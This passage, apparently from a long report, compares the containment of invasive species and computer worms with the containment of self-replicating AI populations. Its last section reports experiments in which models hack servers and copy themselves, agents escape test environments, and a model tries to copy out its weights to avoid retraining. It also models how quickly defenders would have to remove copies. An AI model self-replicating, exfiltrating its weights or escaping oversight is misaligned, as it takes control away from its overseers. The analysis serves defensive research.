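The cost of slowing the front to a given speed also depends on where crews work. In *Optimizing the use of suppression zones for containment of invasive species*, Lampert and Liebhold (2023) found that the cheapest way to allocate treatment across a landscape was often to eradicate the species in the uninvaded area. Under some conditions, the cheapest allocation also included a *suppression zone*, a band between the invaded and uninvaded areas where crews reduce the population without trying to eliminate it.

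A suppression zone can be worthwhile when each individual costs more to remove where the population is sparse, as with pesticides. Thinning the dense population reduces the number of migrants that reach the uninvaded side, which makes eradication there cheaper. Large weeds cost the same to remove everywhere, so managers can put all their effort into keeping the uninvaded side clear.

Lampert extended this work in 2024 to fronts that managers slow or reverse. The algorithm starts with a possible shape for the front, from sparse to dense, and calculates the treatment needed to keep every part of it at or below the target speed. It then adjusts the shape slightly, one point at a time, keeping any change that lowers the yearly cost, until no small change lowers it further. For the spongy moth, the cheapest plan spread mating disruption over a wide band that covered areas where the moth was below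 its Allee threshold and some where it was above.

The best plan for holding the moth to 0.22 km a year, almost a standstill, cost about $56,000 a year per kilometre of front. A plan that slowed the front equally but kept its natural shape cost $278,000. No agency tries to preserve a front's natural shape, so the comparison doesn't show how much Slow the Spread could save. Even the cheaper plan would cost about $124 million a year along 2,200 km, eleven times the program's actual budget.

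Lampert then applied the slope rule, valuing each square kilometre spared at $16,000. The best target speed depended strongly on the Allee threshold. With a threshold of about 1.4 percent of the density the forest can support, it was best to push the front back by 2.4 km a year. With a threshold of 0.5 percent, it was best to let the front advance by 4.8 km a year, and with 0.14 percent, by 9.6 km a year. An untreated front would advance by about 12 km a year. The field estimates that Lampert cites imply a threshold between roughly 0.3 and 1.6 percent at the growth rate used, so the first two results are more realistic than the third.

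The middle result is a 60 percent reduction, the same as the program's goal. This is probably a coincidence, since the result depends heavily on a threshold that differs between regions and that nobody has measured precisely. The regional differences do suggest that a single target for the whole front is a mistake. Pushing the front back may be worth the money where sparse colonies usually die out, but in places like Wisconsin a modest slowdown may be the most that is worth paying for.

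Lampert's advice on where to work needs more caution. The model assumes that moths spread smoothly over short distances, and it leaves out chance, including the unpredictable colonies that form far from the front. Those colonies matter most in Sharov and Liebhold's equation for the front's speed. The case for treating denser populations closer to the main infestation is therefore plausible but incomplete, and funding that treatment by cutting the search for distant colonies would be risky.

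### Whether slowing commits the payer forever

An obvious objection is that slowing, unlike eradication, never reaches a final year of spending.

But each year's work can be worth funding on its own. Slowing the front from 20 to 10 km a year for one year leaves it 10 km behind where it would have been, and that gap remains even if the program closes the next day. The moth therefore reaches every wood ahead of the front six months later. The year's work costs about $514 for each square kilometre spared, and a year's interest on that at 4 percent is $21, the break-even damage. A government can fund the program while this price seems fair and stop when it doesn't, without losing the delay already gained. In Sharov and Liebhold's equation, the front would also take time to regain its full speed, because new distant colonies would first have to start and grow.

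Pausing and restarting the program would be expensive, because it would have to rebuild its network of trappers and contractors. But abandoning eradication is riskier, because a government that gives up halfway has paid the higher yearly cost without reaching the point where it can stop paying.

A plan to slow an invasion can also include when to stop control. *Optimal Control of Spreading Biological Invasions* (Carrasco, MacLeod and colleagues, 2009) modeled a possible invasion of Britain by the Colorado potato beetle over 20 years, assuming that an agency could slow the beetle by no more than a fixed amount each year. The best plan was to work at full effort until a certain date, then accept the invasion if the beetle was still present. Delaying the start of control was never the best option.

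The date itself is a poor guide for a real program. The model excludes everything after year 20, so saving land in year 19 yields only one year of benefit, and control near the end can't recover its cost. A longer horizon would give the agency reason to continue longer.

The figures for the beetle also seem to contain an error. Carrasco and colleagues put the cost of removal at £119 per km², based on a 1976–77 campaign in Kent. That campaign cost £102,070 in 2005 pounds and covered a radius of 1.6 km, or about 8 km². The cost was therefore nearly £13,000 per km², so £119 looks like the cost per hectare. If so, a year's damage is about 0.4 percent of the cost of removal, not 42 percent. Their own results favor leaving an invader alone when that ratio is below 4 percent. The error doesn't affect the general argument for setting a stopping date, but it may undermine the recommendation to fight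 the beetle.

None of these calculations includes the chance that someone will find a cheaper way to control the invader during the delay. That chance favors slowing over doing nothing. It also favors slowing over expensive immediate eradication, provided that the infestation doesn't grow too large for the new method in the meantime.

### Who pays and who benefits

The people who gain most from a slower front live ahead of it, often in states the moth won't reach for decades. States well behind the front gain almost nothing, because they already have the moth and need to suppress it instead.

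Slowing can look like a poor investment to a single state at the front, as the table of break-even damages shows. For a state that has 200 km of uninvaded land ahead of the front and counts only the damage within its own borders, slowing is worthwhile only if the moth does at least $104 of damage per km² a year, five times the break-even figure for the whole country. For a state with 100 km left, the threshold is $206. If the moth does $62 of damage per km² a year, both states would be right, counting only their own damage, to refuse to pay for a program that benefits the country three times as much as it costs. This is a strong argument for federal money, which covers about three-quarters of the program's budget.

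Federal funding doesn't remove the delay between spending and benefits. At $62 per km², the annual damage avoided first exceeds the annual budget in the program's ninth year. Total savings exceed total spending only after about 17 years, even without discounting.

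## Containment of screwworm, emerald ash borer and computer worms

The spongy moth suits a containment program unusually well because it breeds once a year, its females can't fly, and a cheap trap attracts its males. Governments and engineers have also tried to contain the screwworm, a livestock parasite; the emerald ash borer, a tree-killing beetle; and computer worms, the nearest precedent for AI systems that copy themselves. Each lacks at least one of the moth's convenient traits.

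### The screwworm barrier in Panama

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its maggots eat living flesh and can kill an untreated animal within one or two weeks. Like the spongy moth, it spreads short distances on its own and long distances with people. APHIS's *NWS Myth Busters* attributes rapid spread within a country mainly to people moving infested animals long distances. Ranchers and vets find most infestations by checking wounds, which works better for cattle than for wild deer.

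The United States eliminated the screwworm fly with sterile males. Workers rear flies in a factory, sterilize the pupae with radiation and release the adults, mostly from aircraft. A wild female usually mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026), the country declared itself free of the fly in 1966, except for Texas, which followed in 1982. The campaign then moved south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién Gap in eastern Panama, where the land is narrow, and left the South American population alone.

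The front was meant to stay in place, which is the strictest form of containment. From 2006 the sterile flies came from a plant in Panama that the two governments ran together. The American share cost about $20 million a year from 2012 and paid for 20 million flies a week and inspections in the barrier zone.

A simple model shows how such a barrier can hold for years and then fail quickly. Suppose *W* wild males and *S* sterile males compete equally for females, and the wild population would multiply by *R* each generation if nobody released any flies. Only a share *W*/(*W* + *S*) of females mate with a fertile male, so the number of wild males in the next generation is

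$$W' = \frac{R\,W^2}{W+S}$$

The population grows only if *W* is greater than *S*/(*R* − 1). Steady releases therefore create an artificial Allee threshold, much as synthetic scent raises the moth's natural one.

With illustrative values of *R* = 5 and 10 million sterile males, the threshold is 2.5 million wild males, so a population of 1 million shrinks. It would still shrink if it doubled to 2 million. If the sterile males instead become half as good at competing for mates, the threshold falls to 1.25 million, and the original 1 million still shrinks. But if both happen, the 2 million wild males are above the lower threshold, and they increase to 2.9 million, then 5.2 million, then 13 million. Releasing a fifth more flies at the start would raise the threshold only to 1.5 million, which is not enough to prevent this.

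### How the barrier failed

APHIS's *New World Screwworm Outbreak in Central America and Mexico* describes a jump from an average of 25 cases a year in Panama to more than 6,500 in 2023. The Congressional Research Service reports that the barrier zone already had 621 confirmed cases in 2022, the most since 2006. The plant raised its output from 20 to 24 million flies a week, and cases fell by 30 percent from August to September. But in January 2023 the fly began spreading beyond the zone, and that July Panama's agriculture minister declared a nationwide outbreak.

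The plant could produce about 100 million flies a week but was running at roughly a quarter of that as the barrier failed. The fly was already in Nicaragua when production rose fivefold during 2024, an increase reported in a letter by the then US agriculture secretary that *Democrats’ and Republicans’ Screwworm Blame Spin* (McDonald, 2026) quotes.

As of August 2026, neither the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), nor any foreign government, nor the World Organisation for Animal Health had publicly announced why the barrier failed. USDA has suggested several contributing factors:

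- The number of cattle in Darién rose from about 64,000 in 2006 to 133,000 in 2022.
- Ranchers knew too little about treating wounds.
- Some of the materials for rearing sterile flies had become scarcer and worse.

An APHIS program manager told Salon that new farms in the barrier region and illegal livestock transport had also contributed (*We once rid the US of this nasty parasite*, 2025).

Several scientists suspect that the sterile flies had become less effective. By 2022 the plant had been breeding the same strain for 16 years, although entomologists told McDonald that it should have replaced the strain at least every eight years. Flies adapted to a factory may compete poorly for wild females. The plant's Panamanian director said in July 2023 that the fly "wasn't being effective enough", but he also blamed the larger cattle herd and climate change. Nobody has a direct test of how well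 a strain works in the field.

Smuggled cattle are a weaker explanation for the breach. Paul Kaiser, a retired geneticist who helped run two sterile-fly plants, points out that people had brought infested animals into Darién from Colombia every year while the barrier held. Smuggling probably did speed the fly's spread once it had passed the barrier. The most likely cause seems to be the combination of a weaker strain and a doubled cattle herd, and the model shows how the two could have caused the breach together even if neither was enough alone.

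### From Panama to New Mexico

The screwworm fly reached Costa Rica by mid-2023, Nicaragua by March 2024 and southern Mexico in November 2024. On June 3, 2026, APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States* (2026) announced a case in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas, about 3,300 km from the Darién in a straight line. The fly covered that distance in under three and a half years, nearly 50 times as fast as the spongy moth spreads without treatment.

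By November 29, 2026, USDA had confirmed 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them that month, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). KEDT's *New World screwworm cases jump to 90* (2026) lists infested cattle in Catron County, New Mexico, which appears to be the northernmost county with a reported case and lies at about the latitude of Los Angeles. Texas had restricted animal movements in parts of 21 counties by November 12, according to KEDT's *New World screwworm cases rise to 130* (2026), and in parts of 45 by the end of the month.

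These numbers are still small. The country had 95,000 cases in 1972, according to The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*, and Mexico had more than 1,500 active cases in late 2026. USDA reported only four new infestations in August and three in September, which people mistook for success. An entomologist quoted in Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) thinks the South Texas summer was too hot and dry for the fly. Separating the effects of treatment from those of weather is also difficult in the moth program.

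The response now depends on the supply of sterile flies. Plants in Panama and Mexico together make about 200 million a week, and a regional director of the Texas Animal Health Commission told Texas Public Radio that this is too few for the infested area. After USDA moved some releases from Texas to Arizona and New Mexico, more cases turned up in South Texas. A third plant, in Edinburg, Texas, should open in April 2027 and eventually make 300 million flies a week.

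Winter may help in the meantime. Temperatures below about 48°F (9°C) for 72 hours kill the fly, Arizona's state veterinarian said at a public meeting in November (KJZZ, *As New World screwworm spreads, Arizona's weather is playing a role*, 2026). But southern Arizona used to be warm enough for the fly to survive the winter, and California and Florida have ideal climates for it.

The barrier was still a sound idea. It kept a continent almost free of the fly for about 17 years at modest cost. Between fiscal year 2024 and May 2026, USDA committed nearly $1 billion in emergency money, mostly to build the Texas plant. That equals about 50 years of American spending on the barrier.

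The screwworm barrier had no backup. The program had only one factory, and thousands of kilometres of suitable country full of cattle and trucks lay behind the barrier. A second plant, in Chiapas, Mexico, had closed in 2012 because officials no longer thought they needed it. When the barrier failed, the fly spread back through most of Central America in about two years, whereas a bad year for the moth program may let the front advance 20 km, and crews can start again from there.

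### The emerald ash borer

The emerald ash borer is a green Asian beetle whose larvae tunnel under the bark of ash trees and usually kill them within a few years. Scientists identified it near Detroit in 2002, but Siegert and colleagues (2014) dated the deaths of ash trees from their growth rings and concluded that the beetle had settled in the area by the early to mid-1990s.

Their map of the dead trees also shows stratified dispersal. Ash death spread at about 4 km a year from 1998 to 2001, then at about 13 km a year as outlying colonies merged with the main infestation. Adult beetles mostly fly short distances, but people carry the larvae much farther in firewood, logs and nursery trees.

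On this evidence, removing colonies should have worked about as well against the emerald ash borer as it does against the moth. Crews in Michigan, Ohio and Indiana tried it by felling every ash within about 800 metres of known infested trees. In the winter of 2003–04, crews in Ontario cleared ash from a strip about 10 km wide between Lake St. Clair and Lake Erie, but the beetle was already on the far side. Agencies largely gave up on eradication within a few years.

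The main problem was detecting infestations. A lightly infested ash looks healthy, and the thinning crown and small D-shaped exit holes often appear only after the beetles have been breeding for several years. Nobody has found a lure for this beetle as powerful as the spongy moth's scent. Surveyors hang purple or green sticky traps baited with leaf odors, but these traps often miss sparse populations. They can find more by stripping a ring of bark from a living ash to attract beetles and later peeling the whole trunk, but this kills the tree and takes hours.

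The equation for the moth's front shows how much late detection can matter. In the earlier worked case, an untreated front moves 20 km a year. We now assume that crews find and destroy every colony ahead of the front as soon as the colony reaches a certain age.

| Age at which crews find a colony (years) | Rate of spread (km per year) |
|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 7.5 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 |
| 9 | 18.2 |
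| Never | 20.0 |

These ages come from the illustrative numbers for the moth and don't apply to the ash borer, but the abruptness should carry over. Because colonies grow exponentially, a difference of a year and a half determines whether a program stops the front or hardly slows it, even though it eventually destroys every colony it finds either way.

Late detection also undermined the 2003 federal quarantine, which restricted the movement of ash wood out of areas where surveyors had found the beetle. In a county with an undetected colony, people could legally sell firewood to anyone until somebody noticed dying trees. The spongy moth quarantine has a similar weakness, but traps usually reveal the moth while it is still sparse.

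APHIS ended the federal quarantine for emerald ash borer in January 2021, when the beetle was in 35 states. The agency said the rules had not stopped the spread and the money would be better spent elsewhere, chiefly on rearing and releasing tiny wasps that parasitize the beetle. Cities can still save individual trees by injecting them with insecticide every two or three years, but this is suppression and does little to slow the front.

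Some insects that live inside wood can be contained. White and Hastings describe control of the ash borer as largely unsuccessful but report that several countries have contained a longhorned beetle by removing host trees and using pesticides. (They call it the citrus longhorned beetle, but the Latin name they give is that of the Asian longhorned beetle.) This beetle also lives inside wood, but it often lays its eggs on the tree where it grew up, so its colonies stay compact for longer.

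### Computer worms and reaction time

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone having to open a file. Code Red, which appeared in July 2001, infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Each infected machine sent probes to random internet addresses and took over any vulnerable computer that answered.

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how fast defenders would have to react to such a worm. In the simulation, 360,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, and each infected machine sent 10 probes a second. Defenders could block all traffic from machines they knew to be infected, or they could recognize the worm's code and filter out any traffic that contained it.

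Even with every network taking part, keeping infections below 1 percent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours required blocking each infected machine within about 20 minutes. Filtering allowed about two hours, because a single filter stops every copy of the worm, including copies on machines not yet identified as infected.

The limit is 20 minutes because an infected machine sending 10 probes a second sends 12,000 in that time, and about one probe in 12,000 hits a vulnerable machine. If defenders block each infected machine sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average and the outbreak dies out. For a worm that probes ten times as fast, the limit is two minutes. In January 2003 the Slammer worm doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most vulnerable machines in about ten minutes, too fast for people to organize any response.

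Moore and colleagues also tested what happens when only some networks install filters. Filters at the largest internet providers worked much better than filters scattered among customers' networks, because more traffic passes through the big providers. They concluded that defenders would need to cover nearly all the paths between machines. A rough calculation with their Code Red figures shows why. Suppose one machine is infected at the start and filters come on after two hours, when about 400 machines are infected.

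| Share of paths with filters | Vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | Nearly all |
| 90% | 47% |
| 95% | 3% |
| 97% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

Incomplete filters slow the worm without stopping it. At 97 percent coverage, infections still double about every eight hours, compared with every 14 minutes without filters. The delay helps if administrators use it to repair the vulnerable machines, so that the worm has none left to infect.

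A barrier zone would not help against Code Red, because the worm had no front. An infected computer was as likely to probe a machine in Oslo as one in the same building. Defenders therefore had no band of outlying colonies to search first and needed filters everywhere at once. Some worms do favor nearby addresses, which makes their spread somewhat more local, but even those usually send some probes far away.

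### Conficker after its control channels were gone

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Later versions also spread through USB drives and weak passwords. Infected machines checked for instructions at 250 new web addresses a day, which the worm calculated from the date. In early 2009 the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, began registering those addresses before the worm's makers could use them. The makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group persuaded registries in more than 100 countries to help block them.

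This largely worked. The makers sent an update to some machines in April 2009 through direct links between infected computers, but they made little use of the network and later abandoned it.

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analyzed six years of connections from infected machines to the addresses that defenders had taken over. They found that nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker, down from several million at the peak. National centers set up to help people clean their computers made no visible difference. Infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, the old system on which the worm did best.

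Infected machines contacted the defenders' servers automatically, which gave the defenders a daily list of internet addresses to investigate. This was far better information than any moth trapper gets. The difficulty was removing the worm, because the defenders had no right to enter a stranger's computer. They had to rely on internet providers to warn customers, and on customers to act. Many owners had little reason to remove a worm that no longer did them noticeable harm.

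Whether Conficker counts as contained depends on the goal. Defenders prevented most of the damage its makers could have done, which is closer to suppression than to containment, but the worm survived for years on machines whose owners never installed the patch.

### Whether containment is any easier than eradication

The weed review discussed earlier, *A review and refinement of the concept of containment* (Grice, Murphy and colleagues, 2020), is relevant to all these cases. People commonly fall back on containment when eradication has failed or looks too expensive. Grice, Murphy and colleagues think this is often a mistake, because managers still have to eradicate whatever crosses the boundary. They advise managers to draw an exact boundary around each infestation and to work simultaneously on infestations that have suitable habitat between them. Containing one patch achieves little if another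 nearby keeps seeding the same ground.

The screwworm supports their argument. In 2016 a small, isolated outbreak appeared among deer in the Florida Keys, well north of the barrier. Crews released sterile flies, treated animals and eradicated the outbreak by March 2017 for about $3.2 million. In 2023 the fly crossed the barrier in greater numbers than one sterile-fly factory could match, and containment failed because local eradication had failed. Crews fighting the ash borer could fell any tree but couldn't tell where a colony ended. The people fighting the Conficker worm couldn't treat many of the infections they had located.

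The premise holds for the moth program, since its crews eradicate colonies every year, but the program's record is evidence against the conclusion that containment must be as hard as eradication. Crews can kill the moths in a block of 2,000 hectares, but not every moth in eastern North America. The Allee threshold makes the difference in difficulty larger, because crews don't have to kill the last moths in a colony. Crews don't have this advantage with many weeds, because a single plant may be able to seed itself and its buried seeds can sprout years later.

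Breaches are also less serious when the goal is only to slow the spread. Suppose crews treat 150 colonies a year and have a 90 percent chance of eliminating each one. The chance of eliminating all 150 is about one in seven million, so a program that had to prevent every breach would almost certainly fail in its first year. In a program meant to slow the spread, crews would treat the surviving colonies again, about 15 on average.

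That second chance helps only if the survivors haven't grown too much by then. A missed moth colony in the earlier example is 2.7 times as large at the next annual search. Screwworms can complete a generation in about three weeks in warm weather, so a population that only doubled each generation would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year if nothing limited it. Inspectors therefore have to check animals every few days during an outbreak. Code Red spread faster still, and leaving a machine infected for 20 minutes was already too long.

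## Whether a spreading AI population could be contained without eradication

The worms Code Red and Conficker were fixed programs that could break into only the kinds of machine their makers had planned for. An AI system that copied itself might find a different way into each machine, so some researchers expect it to be harder to stop than any earlier worm.

Suppose copies of an AI system are running on computers whose owners never agreed to it. Each copy looks for other computers, breaks into them and starts more copies there. Defenders find and shut down many copies but can't find them all, so eradication is out of reach for now. Could the defenders keep the population small, or at least slow its growth, as Slow the Spread does with the moth?

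### What AI systems have done so far

No spreading AI population is known to exist. In October 2026, the Financial Express article *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said there was no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" yet. But the abilities one would need have improved quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, analyzed the scenario in 2024. According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of rogue agents. METR still gave low priority to a specific test threshold for replication and focused on broader abilities, such as adapting to new situations.

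The UK's AI Security Institute tests the separate steps of replication in controlled settings. Models' success rates rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. Models were good at tasks such as dealing with companies that rent out computers, but struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and keep access to it. The institute warns that a model could pass every separate test and still fail at the whole sequence.

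*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence, in which a model had to break into a vulnerable server, install a working AI model there and get it to answer questions. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of attempts and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81 percent. The Claude models installed a different model, Qwen3.5, because they had no access to their own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

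Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, installed a copy of itself in 33 percent of attempts. In a separate run, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. But each server had one easily exploited flaw and no defenses, and the instructions specified which machine to attack.

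*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI-driven worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. After seven days the worm had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation. A single attempt to break in and gain full control worked 44 percent of the time, but other copies could try again. Every machine had a planted weakness and none had active defenses. In the main runs, the worm used a shared pool of GPUs, the processors that run large AI models, so it did not have to set up its model on captured GPUs. In a separate test, this setup succeeded in 69 percent of attempts.

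Anthropic examined whether an AI population could run on cheap household devices, in experiments described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. GLM-5.2, a model of more than a terabyte, spread an installation to all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials, but it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each machine. None of the other downloadable models that Anthropic tested could complete the process without GLM-5.2's direction. Anthropic projected that a model of up to 30 billion parameters could be capable enough by the end of 2026.

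The researchers had left the test machines open to entry, and Anthropic called the result an "upper bound on real-world success" (Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI*, 2026). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw some "vendor exaggeration" in the announcement (Global News, *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, 2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, was more neutral, saying the likelihood was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026).

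AI agents have also reached outside systems during tests. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* mentions several incidents in 2026 in which models broke into private and government websites. In one, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment, broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and left notes for one another. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes an earlier case in which an experimental agent escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. Neither article describes a self-sustaining population, in which copies keep themselves running and multiply on captured machines.

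A model that can replicate won't necessarily try to. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but other researchers have provoked them. Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. A person could also release a replicating system on purpose, which would pose much the same containment problem.

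### Colonies without a front

Moth crews know roughly where to look because most colonies that matter start within 170 km of the main infestation. The chain of AI copies from Canada to India was not limited by distance. A copy can spread to any machine it can reach and break into, so defenders can't confine their search to a strip near the existing population.

Computers cluster in networks. A copy of an AI inside a company's network can often reach machines that are closed to outsiders, and it may find passwords on one machine for another. If copies spread easily within a network and only occasionally jump to a new one, their spread is a form of stratified dispersal. Defenders could treat each infected network as a colony and clear it before copies spread to other networks.

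Clearing a colony of AI copies might be worth more than clearing a moth colony. When crews remove moth colonies near the main infestation, it soon covers most of the ground they saved. An AI population has no front that inevitably overruns a cleared network. The network can be infected again from anywhere, but its owner can repair the weakness that let the first copy in, which nobody can do for an oak wood.

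Hardware may be a better guide than distance in the search for copies. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, easily hacked servers with suitable GPUs. Such servers are a small share of the internet, so their owners and the companies that rent them out could concentrate on checking them. Checking servers would help much less against copies that could run on household devices. One ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked machines, infected more than two million such devices at its peak.

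Some AI populations would also have a main infestation worth attacking. Only five of the 33 machines in Guan and colleagues' network were designated as GPU hosts. Copies on the other 28 could extend the worm's reach but had to send their questions to a model running elsewhere. Like weeds on poor ground that depend on seed from a nearby field, these copies would be better controlled by attacking their source. Defenders would need to shut down nearly all the GPU hosts, however, because any that remained could serve every copy that still had a connection.

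An agent that runs on a commercial provider's model is easier to stop, because the provider can close the account. Copies that carry their own weights, like those in the chain across three continents, have no common provider that could cut them off.

### Whether a few surviving copies would die out

Crews don't have to kill every moth in a colony, because a colony that falls below the Allee threshold tends to die out on its own. Defenders would have the same advantage against an AI population only if it had a similar weakness.

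The need for income doesn't create an Allee threshold, because a copy needs the same income whether it is alone or one of a million. Renting a single GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $730 to $1,460 a month. A copy that rents its machine has to earn at least that much to keep it, though a copy on a hijacked machine pays no rent. Even a single renting copy could multiply if it kept earning enough, and cutting off the income would stop a population of renting copies at any size.

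A real Allee effect requires copies to do better when there are more of them. The best example comes from an Anthropic experiment in which researchers ran Gemma4-26B across 15 linked cheap television boxes. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic estimated that a model working at this pace would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on a new host.

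If owners unplugged or reset 5 percent of their boxes each day (an invented figure), the chance that all 15 boxes in such a group would stay on for 71 hours would be about 10 percent. At 1 percent a day, the chance would be 64 percent. A group with spare boxes would do better, but an isolated group with none could easily fail before it reproduced. Defenders might therefore contain a population of this kind without finding every device.

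Copies that run on one good GPU don't have this weakness. They don't need a partner, and a single copy started the chain from Canada to India. Sharing passwords and computing power probably helps larger populations somewhat, so there may be a weak Allee effect, as in cordgrass. If defenders removed 99 percent of such copies, the rest could still multiply, and might do so faster if the cleared machines remained vulnerable.

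### Finding the copies

The female moth's scent is useful to trappers because she has to release it to breed. An AI may also be detectable when it copies itself. The largest model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' experiments had to move about 119 gigabytes of weights to each new machine. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Digi24's *Un studiu a observat cum sistemele IA se pot autoreproduce*, thinks sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would be very conspicuous. He expects even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less frightening. A model shared among household devices would also generate a lot of traffic, because the devices must keep exchanging data.

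This signal is less distinctive than the moth's scent. Companies that work with AI routinely move large models and run GPU servers, so a new copy could look like normal activity. Few people monitor the traffic from a television box. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, while each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes.

Decoy computers, which security researchers call honeypots, are the closest thing to a pheromone trap. Nobody has a legitimate reason to break into one, so an attack on it is a clear warning. If 1 percent of the machines that an AI's copies attack are decoys, a copy that attacks 100 machines at random has a 63 percent chance of hitting at least one decoy. A copy that attacks only ten has about a 10 percent chance, but it will also tend to make fewer new copies. As with moth traps, defenders are most likely to notice the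 copies that would spread fastest.

A decoy also tends to reveal which machine the attack came from. Conficker's defenders had that information every day and still couldn't clean many of the machines. Detectors would therefore have to be paired with a removal system that includes internet providers or equipment makers with the authority and a reason to act.

### How quickly defenders must remove copies

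Call each infected computer a site. If a site founds *b* new sites a day and defenders remove it after *D* days on average, it founds *bD* sites before it disappears. Numbers shrink only if

$$bD < 1$$

Anthropic described the same condition when it said a slow network could keep growing if compromised devices infected enough others, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

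The next table uses an invented value of *b* = 0.1, so each site founds a new one every ten days on average. It starts with 1,000 sites and assumes that defenders are equally likely to remove a site on any day, so the population grows at a rate of *b* − 1/*D* a day.

| Average days until removal | New sites per site | Change in numbers | Sites after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7 | Halve every 16 days | 21 |
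| 10 | 1.0 | Stay level | 1,000 |
| 14 | 1.4 | Double every 24 days | 13,000 |
| Never removed | – | Double every 7 days | 8.1 million |

Defenders contain the AI population if they remove sites in 7 days but not if they take 14, even though they eventually remove every site in both cases. With 14-day removal, growing from 1,000 sites to a million would still take 242 days instead of 69, a delay of just under six months. A program against the moth can gain another 10 km of ground every year for decades, but the delay against the AI population ends once the copies have filled the available machines, unless defenders use it to repair those machines or learn to respond faster.

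Nobody knows *b* for a population outside the laboratory, but the experiments give some idea of how fast defenders might have to be. The first row below assumes that a copy always has an easy target available and never fails. The second treats growth in Guan and colleagues' network as exponential, which fits only roughly because the growth was closer to linear. The last two use Anthropic's estimated set-up times and assume that every attempt works.

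| Case | New sites per site per day | Removal needed within |
|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues' chain of servers | 24–48 | 30–60 minutes |
| Guan and colleagues' worm | About 0.4 | About 2 days |
| Qwen3.5-9B on television boxes | 0.5–0.9 | 28–51 hours |
| Gemma4-26B on television boxes | 0.2–0.3 | 3–6 days |

Defenders who needed ten days to remove a copy would fail in every row, but these conditions mostly favor the copies, and small models can't yet complete the sequence reliably. If a copy needed ten days to find and install itself on each suitable server, *b* would be about 0.1, and removal within ten days would be just enough to keep the number of copies steady. The difficulty of finding targets could therefore matter more than the speed of copying.

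A spreading AI population could grow quickly even if each copy takes more than a day to set up, because the copies would work at the same time. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years, even at Anthropic's fastest estimate of 28 hours per device. But if each copy founded another every 28 hours, with no failures or removals, a single copy would become two million in less than 25 days. Failures and removals could slow this growth or make the population shrink.

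Defenders can also lower *b*. Halving it to 0.05 in the invented example makes removal in 14 days fast enough. Guan and colleagues suggest isolating parts of networks from one another and making every user and device prove its identity before connecting. They also propose adapting their worm to find weaknesses so that owners can repair them. Unlike faster removal, these measures work against copies that nobody has detected.

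The table assumes that defenders respond just as quickly to a million sites as to a thousand, but in practice they have a limited number of people. Removing 1,000 sites in an average of 7 days means removing about 143 a day. With *b* = 0.1, those sites found only 100 new ones a day, so the number of sites falls. If there were 2,000 sites, they would found 200 a day, and the same defenders, still removing about 143 a day, could not stop the number from growing.

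Defenders can shrink the population only while it occupies fewer than 1,430 sites. Above that limit, it grows faster than they can remove it. Their work creates an artificial Allee threshold, as the sterile-fly factory did for the screwworm, and in both cases a sudden increase can push the population past the threshold. A small team that acts early may therefore achieve what a much larger team can't later. Automated removal would raise the limit, but defenders would have to be sure that it didn't shut down legitimate systems.

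Chance helps the defenders when there are only a few copies. At *bD* = 1.4, a population that starts with one site has a 71 percent chance of dying out, because defenders often remove the site before it has founded another. A population that starts with ten sites has only about a 3 percent chance of dying out.

### Copies that adapt

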